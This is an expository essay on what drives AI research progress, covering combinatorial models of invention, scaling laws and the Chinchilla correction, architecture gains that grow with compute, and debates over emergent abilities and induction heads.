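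Take P = 1, μ = 0, α = 0.01 and ten items at the start. On average, each single item then produces a new one every hundred steps, and each pair every 10,000 steps. The first step adds about 0.105 items, nearly all of it from single items. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Step | Number of items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 100 | about 30 |
| 200 | about 115 |
| 240 | about 375 |
| 250 | more than 5,000 |

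The first doubling takes about 65 steps and the fifth takes 21, though the rules stay the same. Growth speeds up because there are far more possible pairs, triples and groups of four once there are a few hundred items. By step 240, each of those three group sizes produces more new items than single items do.

A person who extended the trend from the first 200 steps would badly underestimate what came next, while someone who knew the equation would do much better. In a version of the model with random successes and no limit on the size of combinations, Steel and colleagues calculate that the number of items becomes infinite after 242 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 12. By the same formulas, an observer who counted 100 items could expect the jump to infinity in about 47 more steps, give or take four. The steep rise is predictable to someone who knows the values of P and α, but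 nobody knows them for a real technology.

The pool can also die out. When Steel and colleagues set μ to 0.01, the pool grew explosively in seven of their ten random runs and lost every item in the other three.

They suggest that the model describes the history of human tools, from a dozen or so stone implements to billions of products, but the match is only qualitative. The number of real products never becomes infinite, and Weitzman's argument about limited resources gives one reason why.

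*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on these models, gives an example that starts with 100 ideas, where 1% of pairs are useful. These ideas form 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas, and the next round yields 61 more. By the sixth round, there are 153 million untested pairs. If each test costs a million dollars, testing them all would cost several times the annual output of the United States. From then on, the pace depends on how many tests people can pay for.

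Jones avoids this limit by assuming that people can dismiss most bad combinations without testing them, as a cook can reject chicken ice cream without making any. AI researchers can dismiss some this way, but the earlier sections give many examples of plausible ideas that failed and odd ones that worked. Where a test means a training run, Weitzman's assumption seems closer to the truth. If a laboratory doubles its number of tests every year and the tail is exponential, the best result improves by an average of 0.69/λ a year, and this rate does not accelerate. If the number of tests per year stays constant, progress slows.

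### When a combination should become a component

Turning a successful combination into a ready-made component saves people from assembling it again, but gives them one more component to search through. Fink and Teimouri worked out when the saved work outweighs the extra searching. They imagine a person who picks components at random and makes everything those components allow.

In their smallest example, the components are the letters a, b, c and d, and the products are ten English words. Letters can repeat, so "dad" needs only a and d. One word needs a single letter, five need two letters and four need three. Drawing one letter at random makes 0.25 words on average. If "ad" is added as a fifth component, four words need only one component, so a single draw makes an average of 4 × 1/5 = 0.8 words, 3.2 times as many. With three draws, however, the average falls from 4.25 words to 4.0. Three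 letters drawn from the original four already include both a and d half the time, and drawing "ad" can take the place of a letter that is still needed.

Fink and Teimouri ran the same test on larger collections, using combinations of up to five components.

| Collection | Combinations tested | Share that help when turned into a component |
|---|---|---|
| English words, made from letters | 128,413 | 3.4% |
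| Recipes, made from ingredients | 65,157,341 | 0.015% |
| Drug therapies, made from individual drugs | 3,130 | 44% |

They call helpful combinations rare, which is true of words and recipes but hardly of drugs. In all three collections, at least 96% of the helpful combinations were themselves complete products, as "ad" is a complete word. This supports Arthur's view that people build technologies out of finished technologies. Making the best pair into a component twenty times in a row multiplied the number of possible products by 2 to 28.

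Software libraries do something similar for AI. A researcher who can call a fast, tested attention function needs one component where a predecessor needed a dozen, and can try designs that would once have taken weeks to program. A new tool may therefore lead to a burst of improvements elsewhere, as FlexAttention did in a small way in the speedrun. However, the model assumes random choices, and researchers choose their components with some care, so having an extra option probably hinders them less than it hinders the imaginary word-maker.

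### Unfamiliar combinations

Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, argues that experiments with new components and new combinations produce inventions that are less useful on average but vary more in usefulness, which leads to both more failures and more breakthroughs. Using statistical models of patent citations, Fleming confirmed that new combinations vary more.

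Unfamiliar changes can produce large gains more often than familiar ones, even if their average gain is lower. Suppose the gains from familiar changes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while those from unfamiliar changes have mean −1 and standard deviation 2. An unfamiliar change is worse on average but about 200 times as likely to bring a gain of more than 4. A laboratory that judges its researchers by their average result would discourage the work most likely to produce a large jump.

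More recent evidence complicates the link between unusual combinations and breakthroughs. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, analysed 41 million scientific papers. They scored each paper on how unusual a mixture of journals it cited, and on whether later researchers cited it in place of the work it built on. This second score, the disruption index, is

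D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ)/(Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

where Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, Nⱼ the number that cite both it and its references, and Nₖ the number that cite only its references. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96. The 2001 paper on the draft human genome, which extended existing knowledge, scores −0.005.

Papers with more unusual mixtures of sources tended to be less disruptive, across all fields, periods and team sizes. Li and colleagues also compared preprints with the published versions of the same papers, and found that disruption tended to fall when the sources became more varied. That fall may partly reflect the length of the reference lists, because revised papers often have longer ones. A longer list by itself makes it more likely that a later paper will cite something on it, which lowers the disruption score.

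The main finding is consistent with the view that inventions are combinations. Disruptive papers usually drew on nearby work to replace an older idea on the same topic. The Transformer fits this pattern well. It combined existing parts, nearly all from neural-network research, and displaced the recurrent networks that did the same job. Li and colleagues speculate that AI systems, which are good at fast and broad recombination, may have difficulty displacing established ideas, but they did not test this.

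### The tail nobody has measured

These models can explain why AI research gives many small gains, long gaps and an occasional large step, even when there is no change in how hard or how well people work. They treat quality as a single number, so they cannot predict which ability will improve. Estimating how large the next step might be also requires knowing the shape of the distribution's tail, which nobody seems to have measured for AI experiments.

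The speedrun record fell from 3.14 minutes in January 2025 to a claimed 6.7 seconds in October 2026, a factor of 28. The last change, the lookup table, accounts for a factor of six, which is just over half of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Dozens of other records account for the rest. A power-law tail would produce this pattern, but one case in one contest is weak evidence for it.

A reliable measurement would need the results of every test, including the failures, which large laboratories rarely publish. Each change would also need enough repeated runs to separate its effect from noise. Even then, a few hundred tests might not show whether the tail is exponential or a power law. For example, an exponential tail with λ = 1 and a power law with β = 3.32 can be scaled so that both put one change in ten above 2.3 and one in a hundred above 4.6. A few hundred results could hardly distinguish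 them, but the typical best of a million changes would be 14 under the exponential and 74 under the power law.

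## Improvements that grow with compute

The search models in the previous section give each combination a fixed quality, but the value of a real change often depends on the size of the training run. The new optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested lost most of their advantage as models grew. Other changes become more valuable with scale, so a design that looks unimpressive in a small test may save most of the compute that a large run would otherwise need. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to the size of a run, can be used to calculate how large this effect can be.

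### The formulas

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss followed simple power laws:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³/D)^0.095

The first power law applies when data is plentiful and the number of parameters, N, is the limit. The second applies when the model is large and the number of training tokens, D, is the limit. In a power law, every doubling has the same proportional effect. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, which is only a 5% improvement, but this held across six orders of magnitude of N. The network's shape hardly mattered by comparison. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model of similar size.

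These laws can't hold forever, because they would eventually take the loss to zero, and text has an irreducible loss. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula that includes it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The other two terms are the penalties for having a finite model and finite data, and together they make up the reducible loss. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

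Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the compute for a model with N parameters and D training tokens is C ≈ 6ND. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who wants a larger model has to train it on less data.

### Two answers about model size

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much data. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems to contradict the formulas above, in which extra data lowers the loss faster than extra parameters. Kaplan and colleagues favored larger models because they learn more from each token and so reach a given loss with less data. Over the next two years, leading developers built much larger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion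 parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and MT-NLG 530 billion, but all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and estimated the best split in three ways. All three gave exponents close to 0.5 for both model size and data, so ten times the compute should pay for roughly three times as much of each. Calculus shows where this comes from. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the loss formula and setting the slope to zero gives

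αA/N^α = βB/D^β

If α and β are equal, the best ratio of data to parameters is the same at every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that with both exponents at about 0.35 and B about 2.85 times A, the ratio is the well-known 20 tokens per parameter.

To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters. The losses below come from putting the two models' sizes into the formula.

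| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for finite model | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Measured score on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Chinchilla also needed much less compute to run. The comparison was imperfect, because Chinchilla used a different optimizer and a slightly different tokenizer, and DeepMind had only these two comparable runs at full size.

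### Why the 2020 advice was wrong

The 2020 team planned its runs for about 130 billion tokens, with a learning rate that fell throughout, and used the losses partway through as the results for shorter runs. Loss improves as the learning rate falls, so a model stopped partway has a higher loss than one whose schedule was set for the shorter run. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made training on less data look less effective than it was. The error was worst for short runs, so it favoured small models with longer training when compute was scarce. It faded as budgets grew, so the best model size seemed to rise faster with compute than it really did.

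Researchers who returned to the question in 2024 blamed other details. Gundlach and colleagues list these as small models, a warm-up of fixed length, and a parameter count that left out the embeddings. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises, lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with fewer than about 80 million parameters should finish training before the warm-up ends, and many of the 2020 models were about that small.

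Embeddings are the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left them out of their parameter counts because doing so gave cleaner curves. But a two-layer model of width 128 has about 0.4 million parameters outside the table and 6.4 million inside it, while a 48-layer model of width 1,600 has about 1.5 billion outside and 80 million inside. Between the two, total size grows 228-fold, but the count without embeddings grows 3,750-fold. If total size and data both grew as C^0.5, leaving out the embeddings would by itself raise the apparent exponent for model size to about 0.6 over this range.

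The power laws fitted the small runs very well but led to a poor split of compute for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much compute this mistake wasted, assuming the Chinchilla formula is correct. By their equation, switching to the better split saves almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.8 at 10²¹, 3.4 at 10²² and 7.3 at 10²³.

Twenty tokens per parameter isn't always the best ratio either. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites evidence that better data lowers the best ratio. Developers also care about the cost of running a model after training, which favours training small models for very long. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 essay on an experiment described below, estimates that the leading models are up to 100 times past the Chinchilla optimum.

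### How a small trial can hide a breakthrough

Suppose an old architecture has a reducible loss of aC^(−α) and a new one has bC^(−β), where β is greater than α. These exponents describe how loss falls with compute, so they differ from the α and β in the Chinchilla formula. Let G be the compute-equivalent gain, so that the new architecture needs only C/G to match the old one at C. Then

aC^(−α) = b(C/G)^(−β)

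G = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every size. If α/β is 0.8, the gain grows as C^0.2, and a thousandfold rise in compute multiplies it by about 4. (C here is the old architecture's compute. Per thousandfold rise in the new architecture's compute, the gain grows by a factor of 5.6.)

The table assumes α/β = 0.8 and two architectures that are equally good at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

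| Compute used by the old architecture | Compute the new one needs to match it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 0.25 |
| 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| 10²² | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 4 |
| 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²³ | 16 |

A laboratory that screens ideas at 10¹⁶ FLOP would drop the new architecture, because at that scale it needs four times as much compute as the old one. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the new architecture would need 94% less compute than the old one.

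Testing at several sizes would help, since the new architecture's disadvantage shrinks as compute grows, but the change is small. With α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, the new architecture's reducible loss at equal compute is 15% higher at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 10% higher at 10¹⁷. A badly chosen learning rate at one of the sizes could easily create or hide a change that small. Few laboratories would pay for a series of larger runs to keep testing an idea that had done worse in every cheap test.

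### From the LSTM to the Transformer

The gain from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer seems to grow with compute. Kaplan and colleagues found a hint of this in 2020, when LSTMs matched Transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones. Gundlach and colleagues have since measured the gain directly, along with the gains from smaller changes.

For their ablations, they used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and tuned the learning rate for each version. They compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all versions could reach.

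| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each sublayer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary positions instead of sine and cosine patterns | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Best of three learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05 |

These changes achieve less together than their separate gains suggest. Multiplying the separate gains of the four refinements that distinguish the Modern Transformer from the Retro Transformer gives a predicted gain of 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33. Putting one old component into a modern network may exaggerate the value of the component that replaced it. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might work even worse than it did in a Model T because nothing around it fits.

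They then trained each design at a range of sizes, subtracted an estimated irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted power laws to the rest. The exponent was 0.093 for the Modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers improve at almost the same rate, so the later refinements give a similar gain at any size. The LSTM's exponent is only 0.72 times the Modern Transformer's, so the efficiency gain from replacing the LSTM grows as C^0.28, or about sevenfold for every thousandfold rise in compute. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

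The curves were then extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023. The gains below allow for this overlap. They multiply to give the total, so the shares in the last column are calculated from their logarithms.

| Source of the gain | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with compute split by the 2020 rule | 352 | 72% |
| Switch to the Chinchilla split | 3.7 | 16% |
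| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total. At a training compute of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions might give only about a 20-fold improvement, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates their curve by about five orders of magnitude. If the true gap between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range.

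The 2020 scaling laws are a reason to be cautious about this kind of extrapolation. They were also neat curves fitted to small models, most of which were larger than the ones Gundlach and colleagues used. The smallest Transformer in the Gundlach study has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 32, so its embedding table alone has 1.6 million parameters, nearly all of the model's total. Gundlach and colleagues avoided one of the mistakes in the 2020 work by measuring the full compute of each run, but they say that more thorough tuning might reveal a better slope for the LSTM. On the other hand, they used sequences of only 128 tokens. If the Transformer is stronger mainly in the later parts of a passage, longer sequences could show a larger advantage.

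### The 22,000-fold estimate

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) had already produced a larger figure using a very different method. It collected published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and token becomes more effective each year. It estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months.

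Gundlach and colleagues give the total improvement over the period as 22,000-fold, which is 6.5 times their own reconstruction. But halving every eight months for eleven full years would give about 90,000-fold. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which implies a total anywhere from about 700-fold to 90 million-fold over eleven years.

The more serious problem is that the method can count gains from growing compute as invention. It measures progress by year, but the compute behind notable models was also growing about fourfold a year. If a design invented in 2017 gets further ahead of the LSTM as runs get bigger, the statistics will show steady algorithmic progress even in years when nobody invents anything. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their model in which the exponents could differ or change over time. These fitted almost as well as the version they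 chose, so the historical data couldn't distinguish between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from benchmark scores instead of loss, also assumes that new methods help equally at every scale, and leaves the alternative to future work.

Whether there is any progress at all can depend on which model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more compute. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer doesn't grow, because they assume it is a constant factor of two.

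One of the 2024 study's researchers has since described its problems in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill disputed this and argued that correcting it might lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. With updated data, the confidence interval for the yearly gain is 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The researcher still thinks progress is fast. His best guess is a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, but that estimate includes post-training, which the 2024 study left out.

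### Better data

Some of the remaining gap may come from data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that what people call algorithmic progress is mostly better training text, though he thinks new architectures and optimizers such as Muon have begun to contribute more. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and text written by other models. The LSTM experiments used the same dataset throughout, so they would not show gains from either change.

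*Pretraining progress is mostly data* tests the idea directly. The experimenters took a public model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations of the two. They couldn't compare losses, because the models had learned from different text, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data were equivalent to 12.0 times as much compute, and six years of better recipes to 3.7 times as much. Here too, the gains overlapped. The two factors multiply to 44, but the yearly rate measured for both together compounds to only about 15 over six years.

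The experiment doesn't show that model design mattered less at the frontier, because even its largest runs were tiny, and many design changes are meant to make bigger runs possible by keeping training stable or fitting it into memory. The advantage of careful filtering may also shrink in large models, which have room to learn from messy text. A collection called the Pile did worse in the experiment than older web text from 2019, but it is much larger, and the experimenters expect it to eventually do better.

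### Discoveries that wait for compute

If many gains depend on scale, some of what looks like a steady supply of new ideas is the delayed effect of a few old ones, which appears as training runs get larger. A slowdown in spending would then slow algorithmic progress too. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research group Forethought, gives a rough estimate of how much. Using an earlier version of the LSTM study, it calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing as it did. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the doubling time would have been about 13 months, and most of that progress would still have come from the Transformer.

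This may understate the effect, because the LSTM study treats mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two later papers in which the gain grows with compute. Their estimates differ, with one finding a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰.

Scale can also make discoveries easier. Forethought points out that even a clumsy Transformer would beat an LSTM by a huge margin at today's compute budgets, so if nobody had invented it in 2017, somebody would probably have discovered it since. On this view, each increase in compute makes a new set of ideas worthwhile. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may be one of them, because there is little to reward until a model sometimes gets the answer right. Epoch AI suggests that it would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

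Someone who has measured two slopes can estimate how a known design's advantage will grow, but not how a design would do if it was abandoned after a small test or never tried. Small tests can also make a design look better than it is. An OpenAI researcher who worked on GPT-4.5, quoted by Epoch AI, said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

This makes it harder to tell whether automated research would accelerate by itself. Estimates of r, which measures how much extra research improves software, usually credit past gains to research alone. If larger training runs produced many of those gains, r is lower than estimated. Epoch AI also thinks some estimates start from too low a rate of progress. Correcting this would raise r, so the net effect is unclear.

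### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that can use ever more computation, chiefly search and learning, had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had put their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and simpler methods overtook these programs as computers got faster.

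The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in an essay called *A Better Lesson* that AI still depended on human knowledge. Convolutional networks have succeeded in computer vision because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. He thought researchers had only moved their ingenuity to other tasks, such as designing networks and collecting labelled data. He also doubted that computing power would keep getting cheaper fast enough to replace that ingenuity.

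The evidence on scaling gives each of them some support. At 2023 levels of compute, an LSTM would have needed hundreds of times as much compute as a Transformer to perform as well. People had to design the Transformer, and they also built the better datasets. But the Transformer improved on the LSTM by dropping the assumption that a network should read text in order, and its advantage grew with compute, much as Sutton would expect. The value of curated data may not last either. Forethought cites a paper that claims filtering helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

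Sutton's lesson is less useful for choosing between general methods. The LSTM was also a general method that learned from data and improved with compute, so the lesson would have given researchers no reason to replace it in 2016.

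## Why abilities can appear suddenly as models improve

Scaling laws predict a model's average loss, but people use models for particular tasks. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers reported that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, although they had trained it only to predict the next token. Given "sea = mer, dog = chien, bread =", it would probably continue with "pain". Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model gets the pattern from the prompt while its weights stay the same. GPT-2 had shown signs of this ability, but GPT-3 was much better at it.

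Few-shot prompts, which include a few worked examples, made it easy to test one model on hundreds of tasks. Many scores rose gradually with model size, but others rose steeply, like the three-digit addition scores in the first section.

### Abilities that smaller models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of such cases, which it calls emergent abilities. The score stays at the level of random guessing until models reach a certain scale, then climbs well above chance. The table gives the scale at which each score first rose above chance or, in the last two rows, at which a technique first helped.

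| Task or technique | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| The same with four or five digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU exam questions, average of 57 topics | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
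| Writing out the reasoning before answering a mathematics problem | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Writing out the steps of eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

Results on the word-meaning test misled even GPT-3's builders. Their largest model did no better than chance in the main version of the test. They suspected the cause was that the model read text only from left to right, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM later succeeded on the test with more compute, while still reading only from left to right.

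Prompting models to write out their reasoning, called chain-of-thought prompting, did not help models trained with less than about 10²³ FLOP. A laboratory that tried it only on small models would have dropped it, like the hypothetical architecture in the previous section. In one study, fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse, although another team soon made it work on smaller models of a different design.

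That exception shows that the scales in the table apply only to particular models and training recipes. LLaMA-13B, a later model, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute. Researchers also tested only a few sizes of each model. GPT-3's largest version has 13 times as many parameters as the next largest, so if a score rose between the two, the curve can't show whether it would have risen gradually across the sizes in between.

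### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns a point only if all ten are correct. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

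| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Wrong tokens out of ten, on average | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Going from five wrong tokens to three adds less than 3 percentage points to the score for whole answers, while going from three to one adds 32. Both steps fix two tokens, but a graph of whole-answer scores shows a jump at the second.

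A short test makes this worse. On 100 questions, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 has about a 90% chance of getting none right, so it appears to have no ability. Multiple-choice tests have a different threshold. As with the benchmark for the cat model in the first section, the score changes only when the right option becomes the most likely.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models from the GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When only exact answers counted, performance on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. The team then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or changed to correct an answer, and performance improved gradually instead. With many more test questions, even the smallest model scored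 above chance on exact answers, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

Their second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Signs of emergence appeared on at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics, and two metrics, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. Some concentration was to be expected, since these are among the most common ways to score a BIG-Bench task. But when the team rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities the model gave to the options, those jumps disappeared too.

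Finally, they deliberately created jumps in vision networks, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed and rebuilt photographs, and their error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the photographs with an error below a cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that read handwritten digits also seemed to improve suddenly when they earned a point only for reading several digits in a row correctly.

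The vision tests show that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created all the reported ones. Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not claim that language models can't have emergent abilities.

### What the smoother scores leave out

In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei replied that people usually want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no use, even if it is closer than −2.591. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) make a similar complaint about edit distance. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000.

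Neither point refutes the claim that the models' underlying improvement was smooth. A stronger objection is that some jumps remain after rescoring. When a model converts words from the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling, even the curve of its loss on the correct answer bends sharply. Some other scores fall over several model sizes before they rise sharply. Under the formula p¹⁰, whole-answer accuracy rises whenever per-token accuracy does, so steady per-token improvement can't produce that initial decline.

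Wei also argues that a smoother score matters mainly if it helps people predict the score they care about, and he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. In the ten-token example, someone who had watched per-token accuracy rise from 0.50 to 0.70 to 0.90 could have forecast the jump in the share of answers that were entirely correct, so a steep rise can be predictable. But that forecast depends on errors being independent. At a per-token accuracy of 0.90, a model gets 0% of answers right if it makes exactly one mistake in each, but 90% right if all its mistakes fall in the same tenth of the answers.

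Berti and colleagues think the BIG-Bench analysis also set too high a threshold for emergence. It used a measure that divides the total rise in scores by the size of a typical step between neighbouring models. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get 85/10, or 8.5, on this measure. By their account, the analysis counted a case as emergent only if the result was above 100.

### Staying at chance until the loss is low enough

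In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted abilities against loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested copies saved during training on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. Models of different sizes scored about the same when their losses were equal.

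Scores on eight of the tests improved from the start of training, but on the other four, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a similar set of exam questions in Chinese, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. Du and colleagues suspect that these four tests are harder. The format doesn't explain the difference, because one of the other eight tests also used multiple-choice questions with examples in the prompt.

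They then repeated the analysis on the two sets of exam questions using continuous scores, including the Brier score. For each question, the Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The models' Brier scores improved throughout training, but dropped below 0.75 only after the loss fell below 2.2. Until then, the models were becoming less confidently wrong but doing no better than a blind guess. A smooth Brier curve can therefore hide a real threshold, which may be partly why LaMDA's jumps disappeared.

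Scores climbed gradually once they rose above chance, so the result is a bend in the curve rather than a leap. Du and colleagues did not apply continuous scores to the mathematics problems, which require several correct steps. The figure of 2.2 also holds only for their text and tokenizer.

Even a close estimate of the loss at which an ability appears would give only a rough idea of the model size needed. Under the 2020 scaling law for model size, loss falls as N^(−0.076), where N is the model size, so the required N is proportional to the target loss raised to the power of about −13. A forecaster who guesses a threshold 5% too high will expect the ability in a model about half the size actually needed. A 10% error makes the size estimate wrong by a factor of about four.

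There is other evidence of thresholds in continuous scores. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Gu and others trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. If the biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, the model memorised almost none of their facts, even after thousands of repetitions. There was a similar threshold for model size, and both thresholds showed up in the loss. The proposed explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and using it for web text reduces the loss more than using it for biographies until the biographies are common enough.

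### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied 34 Transformers during training to find out whether anything inside a network changes suddenly (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). They were looking for the source of in-context learning, and they mainly suspected a pair of attention heads that continues repeated text.

Suppose a passage contains the name "Dursleys", which the model reads as several tokens ending in "urs" and "leys", and the name then begins again. The pair works in two steps:

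1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token into the token after it. The first "leys" now carries a record that "urs" came before it.
2. When the model reaches the second "urs", a head in a later layer searches for tokens with that record. It finds the first "leys" and makes "leys" more likely to come next.

The second head, the induction head, applies a general rule, so it also works on random strings of tokens that the model has never seen. Looser versions might match tokens that are similar but not identical, which would help with tasks such as translating from examples.

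Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 early in training, rose to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then hardly changed. A difference of 0.4 means that, on a geometric average, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, which for the largest models came only 1–2% of the way through training.

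The change made a visible bump in the overall loss curve. Loss is a continuous score, so the objection about thresholds doesn't apply. Predictions also got worse where one would expect. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows the first two appearances of "Mrs", so after the change, models were worse at predicting "Mrs Potter".

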